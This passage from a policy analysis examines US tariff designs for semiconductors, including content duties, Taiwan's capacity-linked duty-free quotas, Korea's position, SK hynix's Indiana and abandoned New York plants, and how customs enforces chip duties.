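The most specific proposals for a content duty concern Chinese chips, because the existing tariffs on them apply only to loose chips and chipmaking materials. When USTR opened its investigation of China's chip industry in December 2024, it included chips built into cars, medical devices and other products. The resulting notice, USTR (2025), lists 18 customs codes covering silicon, wafers, diodes, transistors and integrated circuits. The tariff increase due on 23 June 2027 would therefore not apply to a Chinese chip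 inside a television. USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days earlier, so companies may learn it as late as 24 May.

In *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), Kilcrease and Gertz of the Washington think tank CNAS favour duties on products that contain Chinese chips, as Miller does. They would charge either a percentage of each chip's assessed value or a fixed levy per chip. They propose that the United States, Europe, Japan and other partners adopt the same duty and give each other's chips tariff-free access. A television maker that used Chinese chips would then face similar costs in most of its large markets.

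A fixed levy per Chinese chip avoids the valuation problem, since CBP would need only a count. The average car in the BIS survey contains more than 1,700 chips. If 2.8 percent were Chinese, the average that BIS estimated across all products, the car would contain about 48. At an illustrative 40 cents each, a 50 percent duty would raise $9.60 per car and a levy of $1 per chip would raise $48. But the carmaker would still have to establish the origin of every chip in the car to count the Chinese ones.

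Miller testified that a content duty would probably change what companies buy only at a very high rate. The BIS survey gives some reason to doubt this. Where chip suppliers could compare prices, the median price at Chinese foundries was only 10 percent lower, so even a moderate duty could remove the saving. Switching foundries is a bigger obstacle than price. Suppliers said that no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips they had made in China, and Miller points out that manufacturers often have to redesign a product to use a different chip. These difficulties support the long phase-in he recommends more than they support a very high rate.

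### The September 2025 plan and one-for-one

In September 2025 the Trump administration was considering a much broader content duty. Reuters' *Trump mulls tariffs on foreign electronics based on number of chips*, citing three people familiar with the plan, reported that the Commerce Department would charge a percentage of the estimated value of the chips in each product, rather than basing the duty on their number. The plan could have covered goods from toothbrushes to laptops. One source gave preliminary rates of 25 percent in general and 15 percent for electronics from Japan and the European Union.

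Under the plan, the tariff on a laptop with $300 of chips would have been $75, or $45 if the laptop came from Japan. The rate depended on where the device came from, not where its chips were made, so the tariff would be 15 percent of the chips' value for a Japanese camera with Taiwanese chips and 25 percent for a Vietnamese camera with Japanese chips. This would spare CBP from tracing each chip, but it would reward companies for moving assembly to Japan or Europe, which does not help American chipmaking. The plan did not specify whether Commerce, CBP or the importer would estimate the chips' value.

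Reuters also reported that Commerce had proposed exempting chipmaking tools so that the tariff would not raise the cost of American chip plants, but that the White House disliked the exemption.

Around the same time, officials were reportedly considering a one-for-one rule, under which a company would owe a 100 percent tariff unless it matched each imported chip with one made in the United States. Tom's Hardware noted that companies such as Apple and Dell buy parts worldwide, so tracking every chip's origin would require chipmakers, device makers and the government to coordinate closely. It expected companies already expanding American production, such as Intel and Micron, to gain bargaining power over customers who needed American-made chips. The White House did not confirm the plan.

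Counting chips gives an accelerator the same weight as a power-control chip. A company that imported the eight accelerators in the example, worth $280,000, could balance them with eight American chips at 40 cents each, $3.20 in all. The BIS survey shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Chips from Chinese-owned foundries made up 2.8 percent of all chips by number but 1.3 percent by value, so the average Chinese chip was worth less than half as much as the average of the other chips.

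The count also depends on what counts as a chip. A B200 is one package containing two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If each stack has eight memory dies and a base die, the package holds 74 dies. Counting dies would favour memory makers, because an HBM stack would earn nine credits while a large processor die earned one. Counting packages would favour makers of small, cheap chips. Matching by value would avoid both distortions, but it would require the same price records as a content duty.

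### How the metal duties changed

The United States has already tried charging duty on part of a product's value. From August 2025, CBP charged 50 percent on the copper content of listed goods, and importers split each entry into two lines. One line gave the non-copper value, which was not subject to this duty, and the other gave the copper's value and its weight in kilograms. Importers had to keep evidence such as bills of materials and invoices. If they could not document the copper's value, CBP charged 50 percent on the whole article. An importer of a $1,000 article containing $200 of copper owed $100 with good records and $500 without them.

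CBP used similar instructions for steel and aluminium. According to a law firm's analysis in EMSNow (2026), separating metal from non-metal value caused "considerable confusion" over how to determine the price the importer had paid for the metal.

On 2 April 2026 Trump abandoned the approach. The White House's *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* applied the duties to the full customs value of listed products from 6 April. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Modified “Full Value” Section 232 Metal Tariffs Announced* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make the duties easier to administer and harder to circumvent through downstream products.

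Under the new system, the main metal articles still face a 50 percent duty, while many products made from them face 25 percent. For a third group, the metal duty tops up the ordinary duty to 15 percent until the end of 2027. The table compares the old duty with the duties in the two higher tiers for articles worth $1,000.

| Metal content | Old duty, 50% of metal value | New duty at 25% of full value | New duty at 50% of full value |
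|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | $250 | $500 |
| $500 | $250 | $250 | $500 |
| $800 | $400 | $250 | $500 |

At the 25 percent rate, duty rose for articles less than half metal by value and fell for those more than half metal. To limit the increase on products with little metal, the government removed many of them from the list. White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* (2026) counts hundreds of removals and a few dozen additions. National Law Review adds that some remaining products are exempt if metal makes up less than 15 percent of their weight.

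The government still needs some information about content. A product made entirely with American metal owes 10 percent if the importer shows that an American plant melted and poured the steel, or smelted and cast the aluminium or copper. This test depends on the first stage of production, as a fabrication rule for chips would. The answer is yes or no, so CBP does not have to calculate the American share. A similar rule for chips would help few importers, because hardly any complex product contains only American chips.

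The simpler system still needed corrections. KPMG's *U.S. CBP guidance regarding Section 232 import duties* (2026) describes a new code for listed goods that contain none of the three metals, and a special provision that lets Tata Steel UK keep the lower British rate until 2028 although the reported source of its molten steel is the Netherlands.

The content duty on copper lasted eight months, even though copper is much easier to measure than chips. Copper has a published market price, and a laboratory can check how much of it a product contains. A chip's weight is almost no guide to its value, and two chips that look alike can differ in price by a factor of a hundred. Officials preferred a cruder base after trying the content duty, but this does not prove that a content duty on chips is impossible, because the government may also have wanted higher duties on products with little metal.

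The truck tariff is a more encouraging precedent. According to KPMG, importers of medium and heavy trucks that qualify under the USMCA can pay the 25 percent duty on only the value of the non-American content. Once the Commerce Secretary approves them, importers report foreign content on one line and American content on another. For a $150,000 truck with $60,000 of American content, the duty falls from $37,500 to $22,500.

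This arrangement is easier to run because few companies make heavy trucks, and they can apply model by model before the trucks arrive. Manufacturers also have reason to assemble the evidence because they want the deduction. A chip duty could use the same method to deduct the value of American-made processors from the value of a server. It would work less well for toothbrushes and toys, where the saving might not cover the cost of an application.

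### Ways to simplify a content duty

CBP could publish standard values for chip content. If it decided that chips made up 30 percent of a laptop's value, the importer of a $1,000 laptop would owe $75 at a 25 percent rate, whatever chips were inside. This is the same as a 7.5 percent duty on the laptop's full value. The charge would be about right on average but too high or too low for most laptops. A laptop maker that replaced a Korean memory chip with one from Micron's American plants would pay the same duty.

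The standard would also go out of date. Suppose $100 of the laptop's $300 in chips is memory. If memory prices rise 90 percent, as they did in the first quarter of 2026, and the maker passes on the increase, chips become 36 percent of the laptop's value. CBP could let importers prove a lower figure, but then it would collect less than planned. If half of all laptops contain $200 of chips and half contain $400, importers of the first group would prove the lower figure and pay $50, while the others would accept the standard and pay $75. The average duty would fall from $75 to $62.50.

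A minimum threshold would exempt products with few chips, much as the metal duties exempt goods with less than 15 percent metal by weight. The chip threshold would have to be a share of value, so importers of products near it would still need to calculate the chip content. With a threshold of 10 percent, an importer would owe nothing on a $1,000 appliance with $90 of chips, and $27.50 on one with $110 of chips, which is 25 percent of the chips' value. The threshold would save effort for importers of furniture with built-in chargers, but not for importers of printers.

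CBP could instead tax only high-value chips. In the example server, a minimum price of $100 per chip would leave 10 of the 1,790 chips taxable, and those 10 account for 88 percent of the chip value. The memory chips cost about $31 each, so they would be exempt. If CBP counted each memory module as one chip, 42 taxable items would account for more than 99 percent of the value. The importer could support the figures with a few invoices, and the same approach would work for most AI hardware.

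Sellers would reduce this duty mainly by shifting part of the chip's price to other products or services. If Nvidia charged $5,000 less for each accelerator and $5,000 more for software, the duty would fall by $1,250, unless CBP treated the software as part of the price. Memory makers could do less of this because they sell little besides hardware. The method would also miss nearly all the cheap Chinese chips that worry Miller, Kilcrease and Gertz.

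For those, the government would need supplier declarations and audits to check them. Each company in the chain would state which chips it used, what they cost and who fabricated them. The export rules already use a model certificate that suppliers can pass along. Kilcrease and Gertz suggest another precedent, the law that will bar federal agencies from buying products with certain Chinese chips from 23 December 2027. Federal contractors will have to learn where their chips come from, and the same checks could support a tariff.

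Declarations could be the most accurate method, but many would contain small mistakes. If a car had 100 chip suppliers and each had a 99 percent chance of answering correctly, only about 37 percent of declarations would have no errors. Most errors would involve a few cents of duty, so CBP would need to tolerate small ones. Auditors would also have to check declarations against other documents, often from foundries abroad, because the chips themselves may not show where they were fabricated.

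| Method | Accuracy | Cost to run | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values | Right on average, poor for individual products | Low | Prices change and importers challenge only high estimates |
| Minimum threshold | Depends on how CBP values goods above it | Moderate | Goods close to the threshold |
| High-value chips only | High for AI servers, low for cars and appliances | Low | Sellers move value into software or services |
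| Supplier declarations with audits | Potentially high | High | Missing or false statements about cheap chips |

If the government mainly wants to tax AI hardware, the high-value method is the best of the four. It is close to a finished-chip duty, but it would leave out the server's casing and power supplies. If the government wants to discourage the use of Chinese chips in cars and medical devices, it would need declarations, the only method that identifies those chips. It could begin with a few industries where suppliers already keep detailed records. A tariff on every product with a chip would probably have to rely on standard values, which amount to a low tariff on electronics.

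### Proving the end use

The January 2026 duty does not require CBP to measure chip content, but the amount owed depends on the product's end use, which is difficult to prove at entry. Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (2026), from a customs broker, gives the example of a $100,000 shipment that owes $25,000 or nothing, depending on the use the importer declares. Section 232 duties had long depended on a product's classification and origin, which are settled when it arrives. The product is used only later, often by someone other than the importer.

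The importer may be a server maker that sells to a cloud company, which then rents the machines to others. Suppose a server maker imports 100 H200 servers worth $30 million and saves $7.5 million in duty by declaring them for a qualifying data centre. A year later, the buyer moves half of them, worth $15 million, to a smaller site that does not qualify. The declaration was true on arrival but is no longer true of those servers. The proclamation does not specify whether the $3.75 million of duty on them becomes payable, or who would owe it.

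CBP's January guidance does not specify what evidence would prove an exempt use. The proclamation, as published in the Federal Register, leaves "end-use certifications" and other administrative measures to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult CBP and the International Trade Commission and publish any changes. White & Case points to the older tariff exceptions for farm machinery and parts as a model. Under those exceptions, CBP requires importers to keep and submit documents showing the actual use.

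The general customs regulations for goods with end-use rates require more than a declaration at entry. The importer must intend the qualifying use when the goods arrive, the goods must be put to that use, and the importer must supply proof within three years. If CBP applied those conditions to AI chips, a server maker would need a certificate from its customer and a contract requiring the customer to provide it.

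Evidence would be easiest to find where the exemption depends on who the buyer is. A government purchase order would support a public-sector claim, and financial records would show whether a company met the definition of a startup. An operator could support a data centre claim with its power contract and a delivery record, although neither shows how much of the load serves AI. Research is the hardest use to verify because its definition is loose.

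Snell & Wilmer's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry* advises importers to document their claims well, since CBP may audit even those who have complied fully. The amounts at stake are modest while the duty covers only H200s, MI325Xs and similar chips. If Trump extended the duty to Blackwell and Rubin servers but kept the exemptions, importers could avoid billions of dollars a year in duty by declaring a different code. CBP would then have to check how the servers are used in data centres as well as inspect goods at the port.

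## Duty-free quotas for companies that build in the United States

The exemptions from the January duty depend on how a buyer uses a chip. Under Trump's proclamation, relief in phase two would depend on what the chip's maker has built. A company that adds production capacity in the United States could import a set amount duty-free under an offset quota. CBP would not have to track each chip after it arrives, but the government would have to measure capacity at factories, some of them unfinished. The government has so far published terms only for Taiwan. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Washington will probably apply the same model to Korea and other countries.

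### Taiwan's terms

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on 15 January 2026, the day after the proclamation. Under it, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would provide credit guarantees of at least another $250 billion. In return, according to the US Department of Commerce's fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies adding chip capacity in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duty during an approved construction period. Once the plant is complete, the duty-free amount falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

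Imports above the quota would be subject to a reduced rate, which the fact sheet does not specify. Taiwan's cabinet says the rate would be at most 15 percent, and that Taiwan would get the general American rate if that is lower, according to 聯合新聞網.

The drop from 2.5 to 1.5 equals the plant's own output, so it does not penalize a company for finishing the plant. A company with one unit of new capacity can sell 2.5 units in the United States without duty both before and after the plant opens. It imports all 2.5 before the opening, and afterwards it imports 1.5 and makes one in the country.

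Howard Lutnick has claimed that Taiwan agreed to move up to 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States. If it moved the full 40 percent, the quota would be 1.5 times that, or 60 percent of the original capacity, which equals what would remain in Taiwan. Taiwanese chips would then owe no duty, so the tariff would raise no money from them if the threat of it succeeded in moving that capacity.

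Several terms are still not publicly settled. Thompson Hine (2026) noted in January that the government had released a fact sheet but not the text of the deal. A later trade agreement with Taiwan, summarised in USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, refers back to the memorandum for chips and repeats the promise of preferential treatment without adding numbers. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes the relief as tied to "verified" capacity expansion. Neither government has explained who would verify the expansion, or whether a company that abandoned a half-built plant would owe duty on what it had already imported.

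### A plant that processes 20,000 wafers a month

Suppose TSMC builds an American plant that can process 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 dies as large as the H200's. If 40 work and each B200 needs two, one wafer yields enough dies for 20 B200s.

The size of the quota depends on how the government measures capacity. It could count wafers and let TSMC's customers import chips cut from 2.5 times as many wafers as the plant can process. It could also measure capacity in dollars. At Epoch AI's estimate of $900 for the two dies in a B200, a wafer is worth about $18,000 and a year's capacity about $4.3 billion. But importers would declare the accelerators at Nvidia's selling price, about $35,000 each, so they would quickly use up a quota set in dollars.

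| How the government counts capacity | Yearly capacity | Yearly quota during construction | Yearly quota after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 240,000 wafers | 600,000 wafers, or 12 million B200s | 360,000 wafers, or 7.2 million B200s |
| Value | $4.3 billion | $10.8 billion, or 309,000 B200s | $6.5 billion, or 185,000 B200s |

At that price, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was equivalent to sales of about 3 million B200s, or 12 million a year. The quota from a single plant could therefore cover all of Nvidia's data-centre sales worldwide if it were counted in wafers, but would cover less than 3 percent of them if it were counted in value.

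The table also assumes that the quota renews every year. If the allowance of 2.5 times capacity instead covered a whole three-year construction period, the yearly figures in the third column would fall by two-thirds.

Relief from a 15 percent duty is worth $5,250 on each B200. Under the value measure, the relief totals $1.6 billion a year during construction. That is a useful contribution to a plant like the one TSMC plans in Brazos County, Texas, which Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* prices at $22.6 billion. Under the wafer measure, the relief could reach $63 billion a year if the country imported enough accelerators. A sensible programme would have to grant an amount between the two.

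A company would also have some reason to build slowly. Until its plant opens, it can supply American customers duty-free from Taiwan, where CSIS reports that production costs are much lower. Once the plant opens, part of that duty-free supply has to come from the more expensive American site. The "approved" construction period is the only check on delay in the published terms, so the relief depends heavily on how strictly officials set and enforce the dates.

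The government would also need to set a date after which capacity counts as "new." TSMC's first Arizona plant has been in volume production since late 2024, and the company plans ten fabrication plants and two packaging plants on the site, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). If the first plant counts, TSMC has already earned some quota at the 1.5 rate. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, Trump put TSMC's pledged investment at $365 billion, but a TSMC spokesperson said it was still $265 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*.

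### Who holds the quota when the designer imports the chip

TSMC seldom imports the chips it makes. It delivers finished accelerators to Nvidia's contract manufacturers in Asia, and a server maker or cloud company later files the customs entry. The Commerce fact sheet gives the duty-free allowance to "Taiwanese companies", so on a literal reading TSMC would hold a quota for chips it rarely imports. The quota would have little effect unless TSMC could transfer it, perhaps as a certificate that the importer files with CBP.

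Such a certificate could be worth up to $5,250 per B200. It would be worth little if quotas were plentiful, but if they were scarce, TSMC would decide which of its customers paid the duty. It could sell the certificates or give them to customers that signed long contracts. Quinn, the litigator who wrote about Korea's bargaining position in The Korea Times, expects TSMC to use the preference to strengthen its ties with key customers. A small chip designer without such ties could pay a 15 percent duty on chips made on the same production line as Nvidia's duty-free ones.

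The government could instead give the quota to the chip designer, in proportion to the wafers it buys from American plants. Nvidia could then import 1.5 wafers' worth of chips duty-free for each wafer it bought in Arizona. This would fit the purpose better, because the company paying the higher Arizona price would also receive the tariff relief. It would also prevent TSMC from filling its American plant with one customer's orders and giving the quota to another. But the rule would be harder to apply during construction, when there are no American wafers to buy.

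Both versions leave a practical problem at the port because accelerators normally arrive inside servers. If phase two taxed the full value of servers, CBP would need to know which accelerators in a server had a certificate and whether the certificate also covered the processors, memory modules and casing around them.

Korean memory makers could benefit from TSMC's quota without building anything in the United States. If the government counted a packaged accelerator against the quota as one Taiwanese chip, the HBM inside it would enter duty-free too. SK hynix would then have more reason to send its stacks to Taiwan than to package them in the United States. The quota would not cover the Korean DRAM on a server's memory modules, because that DRAM never goes through TSMC.

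### Korea's promise of equal terms

In a joint fact sheet from November 2025, the United States promised Korea chip tariffs "no less favorable" than those in future agreements with other countries that cover a comparable volume of chip trade. Quinn points out that this promises comparable treatment, not a specific exemption, and that Korea could hardly enforce it in American courts because it is not a binding treaty. In 2018 Korea negotiated an exemption from American steel tariffs, and in 2025 the Trump administration ended it with 30 days' notice.

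Even if Washington keeps the promise and treats the two countries identically, the formula may give Korea very little. Neither Samsung nor SK hynix makes memory in the United States, so the 2.5 multiplier would give them no quota for memory. Samsung is building a foundry in Taylor, Texas, which would earn a quota for logic chips. If the government let companies use that quota for any kind of chip, Samsung could import DRAM under it and SK hynix could not.

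In September, Lutnick warned that chipmakers must build in the United States or pay tariffs. Asked on CNBC whether he wanted to link tariff relief to investment in American chipmaking, he answered "It's exactly right", according to The Korea Times. He cited the administration's drug tariffs as the model. Quinn describes those as starting at 100 percent on patented drugs, followed by duties on generic drugs that would then rise to 200 percent. Lutnick also agreed with a Bloomberg interviewer that Samsung and SK hynix were "on notice".

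The two governments have also not settled whether chip plants are part of the wider Korean investment deal. Wang (2026) reported in *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans* that they were discussing chip investment as part of broader negotiations. Korean officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that the American demands were separate from a $200 billion investment package and could exceed what the two presidents had agreed. If the officials are right, Korea would have to commit more investment to get the equal treatment it was already promised.

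### The Section 301 finding and the 300 percent threat

USTR added to the pressure on 25 November with its Section 301 finding on Korean manufacturing, which focuses on memory chips. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion*, USTR objected to the tax incentives, infrastructure and regulatory changes behind a chip programme that began in 2021 with 510 trillion won ($380 billion) of private investment. It also objected to a new chip cluster in the southwest that the government unveiled in July, to which companies have pledged about 800 trillion won. USTR warned that oversupply could come as soon as the new plants open, and that Korea's concentration of memory production could become a chokepoint after a natural disaster.

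Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the Korean projects were "not responding to actual demand". That is hard to accept for DRAM in 2026, because industry revenue more than tripled in three quarters and American cloud companies kept adding orders. His claim is more plausible for the later 2020s, when TrendForce expects memory prices to fall as new plants open. USTR's complaints about too much capacity and too much dependence on Korea are compatible, because state support can keep foreign rivals out of a market and leave buyers with fewer suppliers. But Washington's preferred remedy, more Korean-owned plants in the United States, would add to world capacity unless the companies cancelled plants in Korea.

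The proposed duty of up to 15 percent on Korean goods largely spares chips, so the finding puts only indirect pressure on memory makers. Makers of other Korean exports could therefore face duties because of a dispute over where Samsung and SK hynix build factories. The duty could go as high as 25 percent for Korea but only 20 percent for Japan and the European Union, and USTR did not explain the difference.

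Trump repeated the threat on 4 December in a speech at the Reagan Library in California. According to UDN's *川普再提關稅 未赴美設廠最高課徵300% 三星、SK 海力士壓力大*, he named Korea, China, Japan, Mexico and Canada and said that companies selling to Americans without building in the United States or hiring American workers would face tariffs of 100, 200 or 300 percent, depending on the industry. The Korea Daily's *Trump Tariffs* (2026) describes the threat as a warning to foreign companies in general. He set no date and issued no proclamation. In the same speech he said that threatening a tariff could be decisive in talks about war and peace, which suggests that the rates were partly a bargaining position.

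A 300 percent tariff on HBM alone would raise only about as much per B200 as a 25 percent tariff on the whole accelerator.

### Why memory is harder to move than logic

A foundry makes each chip for a particular customer, who may pay extra for a nearby plant or for protection against disruption from a war over Taiwan. Ordinary DRAM chips differ little between suppliers, so buyers have less reason to pay extra for ones made in the United States rather than South Korea. Memory makers compete largely on cost, which they keep down by building very large plants close together to share engineers, suppliers, power and water. Korea JoongAng Daily argues that moving these clusters would mean enormous infrastructure costs and higher wages, and that American data centres would end up paying for them.

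The argument suits Korea, but Micron makes memory in the United States, so American production is possible. Clustering is also what USTR calls a chokepoint. Still, the argument shows that a moderate tariff may not be enough to move a memory plant.

CSIS reports that chips cost TSMC 50 percent more to make in the United States. If the same gap applied to memory, a chip that costs $10 to make in Korea would cost $15 to make in an American plant. Making the chip in the United States would avoid the import duty but add $5 to the production cost. At a 25 percent duty, this would save money only if the chip sold for more than $20, and at 15 percent, only if it sold for more than about $33.

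Prices in 2026 are easily high enough. SK hynix's latest results showed $60 billion of operating profit on $75 billion of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix-owned Solidigm is plotting a new $45 billion flash memory factory* (2026). At that margin, a chip that costs $10 to make sells for about $50, and the 25 percent duty would be $12.50. But according to Kwon's *'솔리다임 빼면 3위' SK하이닉스의 속사정* (2026), the company lost more than 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and in a year like that the same chip sells for less than it costs to make. A plant that SK hynix approves now would open in three years or more, when prices may be much lower. At a rate of 100 percent, the American plant would come out ahead at any price above $5, which may be one reason officials threaten rates far above 25 percent.

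### What quota the Indiana plant should earn

SK hynix broke ground on its plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, on 27 August 2026. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes a $4 billion project with an advanced packaging line for HBM and a research testbed. The plant is due to start mass-producing next-generation HBM in the second half of 2029. SK hynix will stack and package memory there, but the dies will presumably come from Korea.

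Taiwan's formula was written for plants that make chips, and it is unclear how much capacity a packaging plant adds. The table compares three answers for a plant that finishes a million stacks a year. Each stack is worth an illustrative $400, made up of $300 in imported dies and $100 in work done in Indiana. The quota is 1.5 times capacity, and the duty is 25 percent.

| What counts as capacity | Yearly quota | Duty on the plant's own dies | Quota left for other memory |
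|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers processed in the United States | 0 | $75 million | 0 |
| Value added in Indiana | $150 million | $37.5 million | 0 |
| Full value of the finished stacks | $600 million | 0 | $300 million |

Under a wafer count, the plant would owe $75 million in duty on $100 million of American work. Counting only the value it adds would halve the bill, but SK hynix would still be better off packaging in Korea if the stacks then entered the United States inside untaxed accelerators. Counting the full value of the stacks would remove the penalty for packaging in the United States, but it would also give SK hynix credit for dies made in Korea. During construction, it would allow $1 billion a year of duty-free memory imports before the plant had packaged anything.

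Under a fairer rule, CBP would admit duty-free any dies that the plant itself uses, and the company would separately earn a quota for other imports based only on the value it adds. In this example, SK hynix could import an extra $150 million of memory duty-free each year. It would not lose money by packaging in Indiana, and it would have a reason to add a plant to make the dies as well.

A quota on American imports doesn't help with stacks that are sent to Taiwan to be packaged with processors. TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona could use the stacks in the United States, so the value of the Indiana plant depends partly on how quickly TSMC builds them. SK hynix also has to decide how much a promised quota is worth beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends and the Indiana plant will still be months from mass production.

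### The Solidigm plants in New York

SK hynix considered making memory in the United States. Its American subsidiary Solidigm, which sells storage drives for data centres, planned to build two plants at Marcy in upstate New York for about $45 billion, possibly rising to $100 billion over time. The plants would have made NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off. No company had made NAND in the United States for years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly playing hardball with Trump admin over 3D NAND fab*. On 4 December, the day Trump made his 300 percent threat, New York officials announced that Solidigm had dropped the plan.

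The project depended on a factory in Dalian, China. SK hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's NAND business, including the Dalian plant, for $9 billion, and took over the plant shortly before the United States restricted equipment for advanced Chinese fabs, as Kim reports in *로이터 "SK하이닉스 450억 달러 뉴욕 투자, 美 대중규제 복병"*. All of Solidigm's NAND comes from Dalian, according to Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025). When BIS withdrew the plant's standing permission, the article predicted that Solidigm might have to build elsewhere. SK hynix finished a second building in Dalian in 2023 but left much of it empty during a slump in the memory market.

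In 2026 the company asked for licences to fill that space with American tools. Solidigm argued that the extra production would help pay for the New York plants and keep it competitive until they opened. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times after late August. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still maintained in late October that the United States would not allow more American tools to upgrade or expand the plant, though the department never formally refused the licences.

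Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that SK hynix does not consider equipping a finished room an expansion. The argument is weak because BIS said in 2025 that it would license equipment to keep existing plants running, and new tools in an empty room would raise output regardless of when the room was built. The company also wanted to make more sophisticated NAND in Dalian, which is clearly an upgrade. Kessler was applying the policy BIS had announced. If he had made an exception for a company that offered $45 billion, Samsung could have asked for the same treatment for its plant in Xi'an.

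The lack of licences is the best-supported reason for the withdrawal. Reuters reported in October that Solidigm had made the American plants conditional on them, and a person familiar with the matter said that BIS had still not granted them as of 4 December, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for the investment. Hochul is a Democrat with a political reason to blame Trump, but her spokesperson's account matches the reporting.

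Solidigm itself has not blamed the licences. It said it was exploring locations for a NAND plant "around the world", and both it and SK hynix said they had confirmed no specific plan. Their wording had hardly changed since October, when the project was still alive. Anthony Picente, the executive of Oneida County, who had worked with the company for months, thought it could not get all the pieces together in time, WAMC's *Solidigm won’t build chip plant Near Utica* (2026) reports. Several of those pieces were separate from the Dalian licences:

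- **The market turned.** NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027 after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. A second person told Reuters that the slowdown had contributed to the decision.
- **A source of outside money disappeared.** A stock market listing could have raised about $15 billion, a third of the cost of the New York plants, according to Kwon (2026), in *투자할 곳 많은 SK하이닉스…솔리다임 자금조달 '고심'*. SK hynix halted its review of the listing on 23 October, citing market conditions, after Korean regulators and shareholders had objected.
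- **A tax credit was about to end.** The federal credit for chip plants expires on 31 December, and Solidigm had pencilled in construction for 2027. At 35 percent, the credit on a $45 billion project could have been worth up to $15.8 billion.

The lost listing probably mattered less than its size suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Solidigm confirms plans to build a fab in the US* reports that when SK hynix dropped the listing, it said it still planned an American plant. The company could also have paid for the plant from its own profits, which weakens the claim that it needed the revenue from Dalian. But money spent in New York would not have been available for HBM or for its Korean plants, where it plans to spend about 1,100 trillion won over the long term.

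The refusal to license the tools was probably enough to stop the project, since Solidigm had made the licences a condition. Approval in early December might not have saved it, because prices were falling and the tax credit was about to lapse. Solidigm may also have used the New York plan mainly to win the licences, in which case the plant was unlikely to be built even with them.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick wants Korean companies to build in the United States, but the export controls run by Kessler, who works under him, kept SK hynix from getting what it asked for in return. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional advisory commission on China, said nothing in the plan would go ahead without a "green light" from the White House. If phase two follows the Taiwan model, SK hynix could now face a high duty with no American wafer capacity to offset it.

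Kwon cites an Omdia estimate that Solidigm will process about 990,000 wafers in 2026. New York plants of the same size would have earned a quota of nearly 2.5 million wafers a year during construction, if the government had counted wafers and applied Taiwan's formula to Korea. That is two and a half times Solidigm's estimated output, so the quota would have been worth most if SK hynix could also have used it for DRAM. The separate 50 percent duty on Chinese chips would still have applied to any NAND that CBP treated as a product of Dalian.

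SK hynix now has a more urgent request before the same officials, for a 2027 licence covering the tools and parts that keep its Dalian plant running. Its current licence is only for 2026, and it was still negotiating the new one in early November.

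## How the two regimes are enforced

Quotas, exempt uses and export licences all depend on what companies state about their goods and customers, and CBP and BIS have to check those statements. CBP can review an importer's paperwork inside the United States, but BIS has to find out whether a licensed chip stayed with its buyer, usually in a country where American officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect.

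### Checking imports

CBP normally releases goods based on the importer's declaration and inspects only a small share. The importer pays the estimated duty within ten working days, and CBP usually settles the final amount about ten months later. It can also audit the company, which must keep its records for five years. An importer that carelessly claimed an exemption for $30 million of H200 servers would owe the $7.5 million of duty and a penalty of up to twice that. For fraud, the penalty can reach the full value of the goods.

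The amount that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects has grown very quickly. It collected about $46 billion in fiscal year 2015, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, it collected $297 billion and put 42 presidential tariff actions into effect, according to CBP's *USBP records zero releases for eighth consecutive month* (2026).

CBP completed 465 audits in fiscal year 2025 and collected $235.5 million from them, double the previous year's total, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP updates customs enforcement statistics*. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of what the agency took in over roughly the same period. The small share shows how much the revenue depends on honest declarations, though it does not measure evasion, because CBP also corrects many entries before it settles the duty. Most of CBP's employees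 work on border security, so the agency's overall size is a poor guide to its capacity to check tariffs. GAO found in 2025 that CBP had no strategic workforce plan for its revenue work and had not determined which skills that work requires, according to FEDweek's *CBP should improve workforce planning and accountability*.

Prosecutors have become more active. The Justice Department started a Trade Fraud Task Force in August 2025, and its total, which includes losses that prosecutors have only alleged, passed $1 billion within a year, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion* reports that CBP also uncovered more than $1 billion of unpaid duty in 2026 under the Enforce and Protect Act, four times the programme's yearly average. But that law covers duties on dumped and subsidised goods, so CBP cannot use it for the chip duty. For Section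 232 goods, it relies on audits, ordinary penalties and fraud suits. According to the consultancy PwC, CBP warned in December 2025 that companies were increasingly sending goods through other countries to evade Section 232 tariffs and other duties.

### Following chips after a sale

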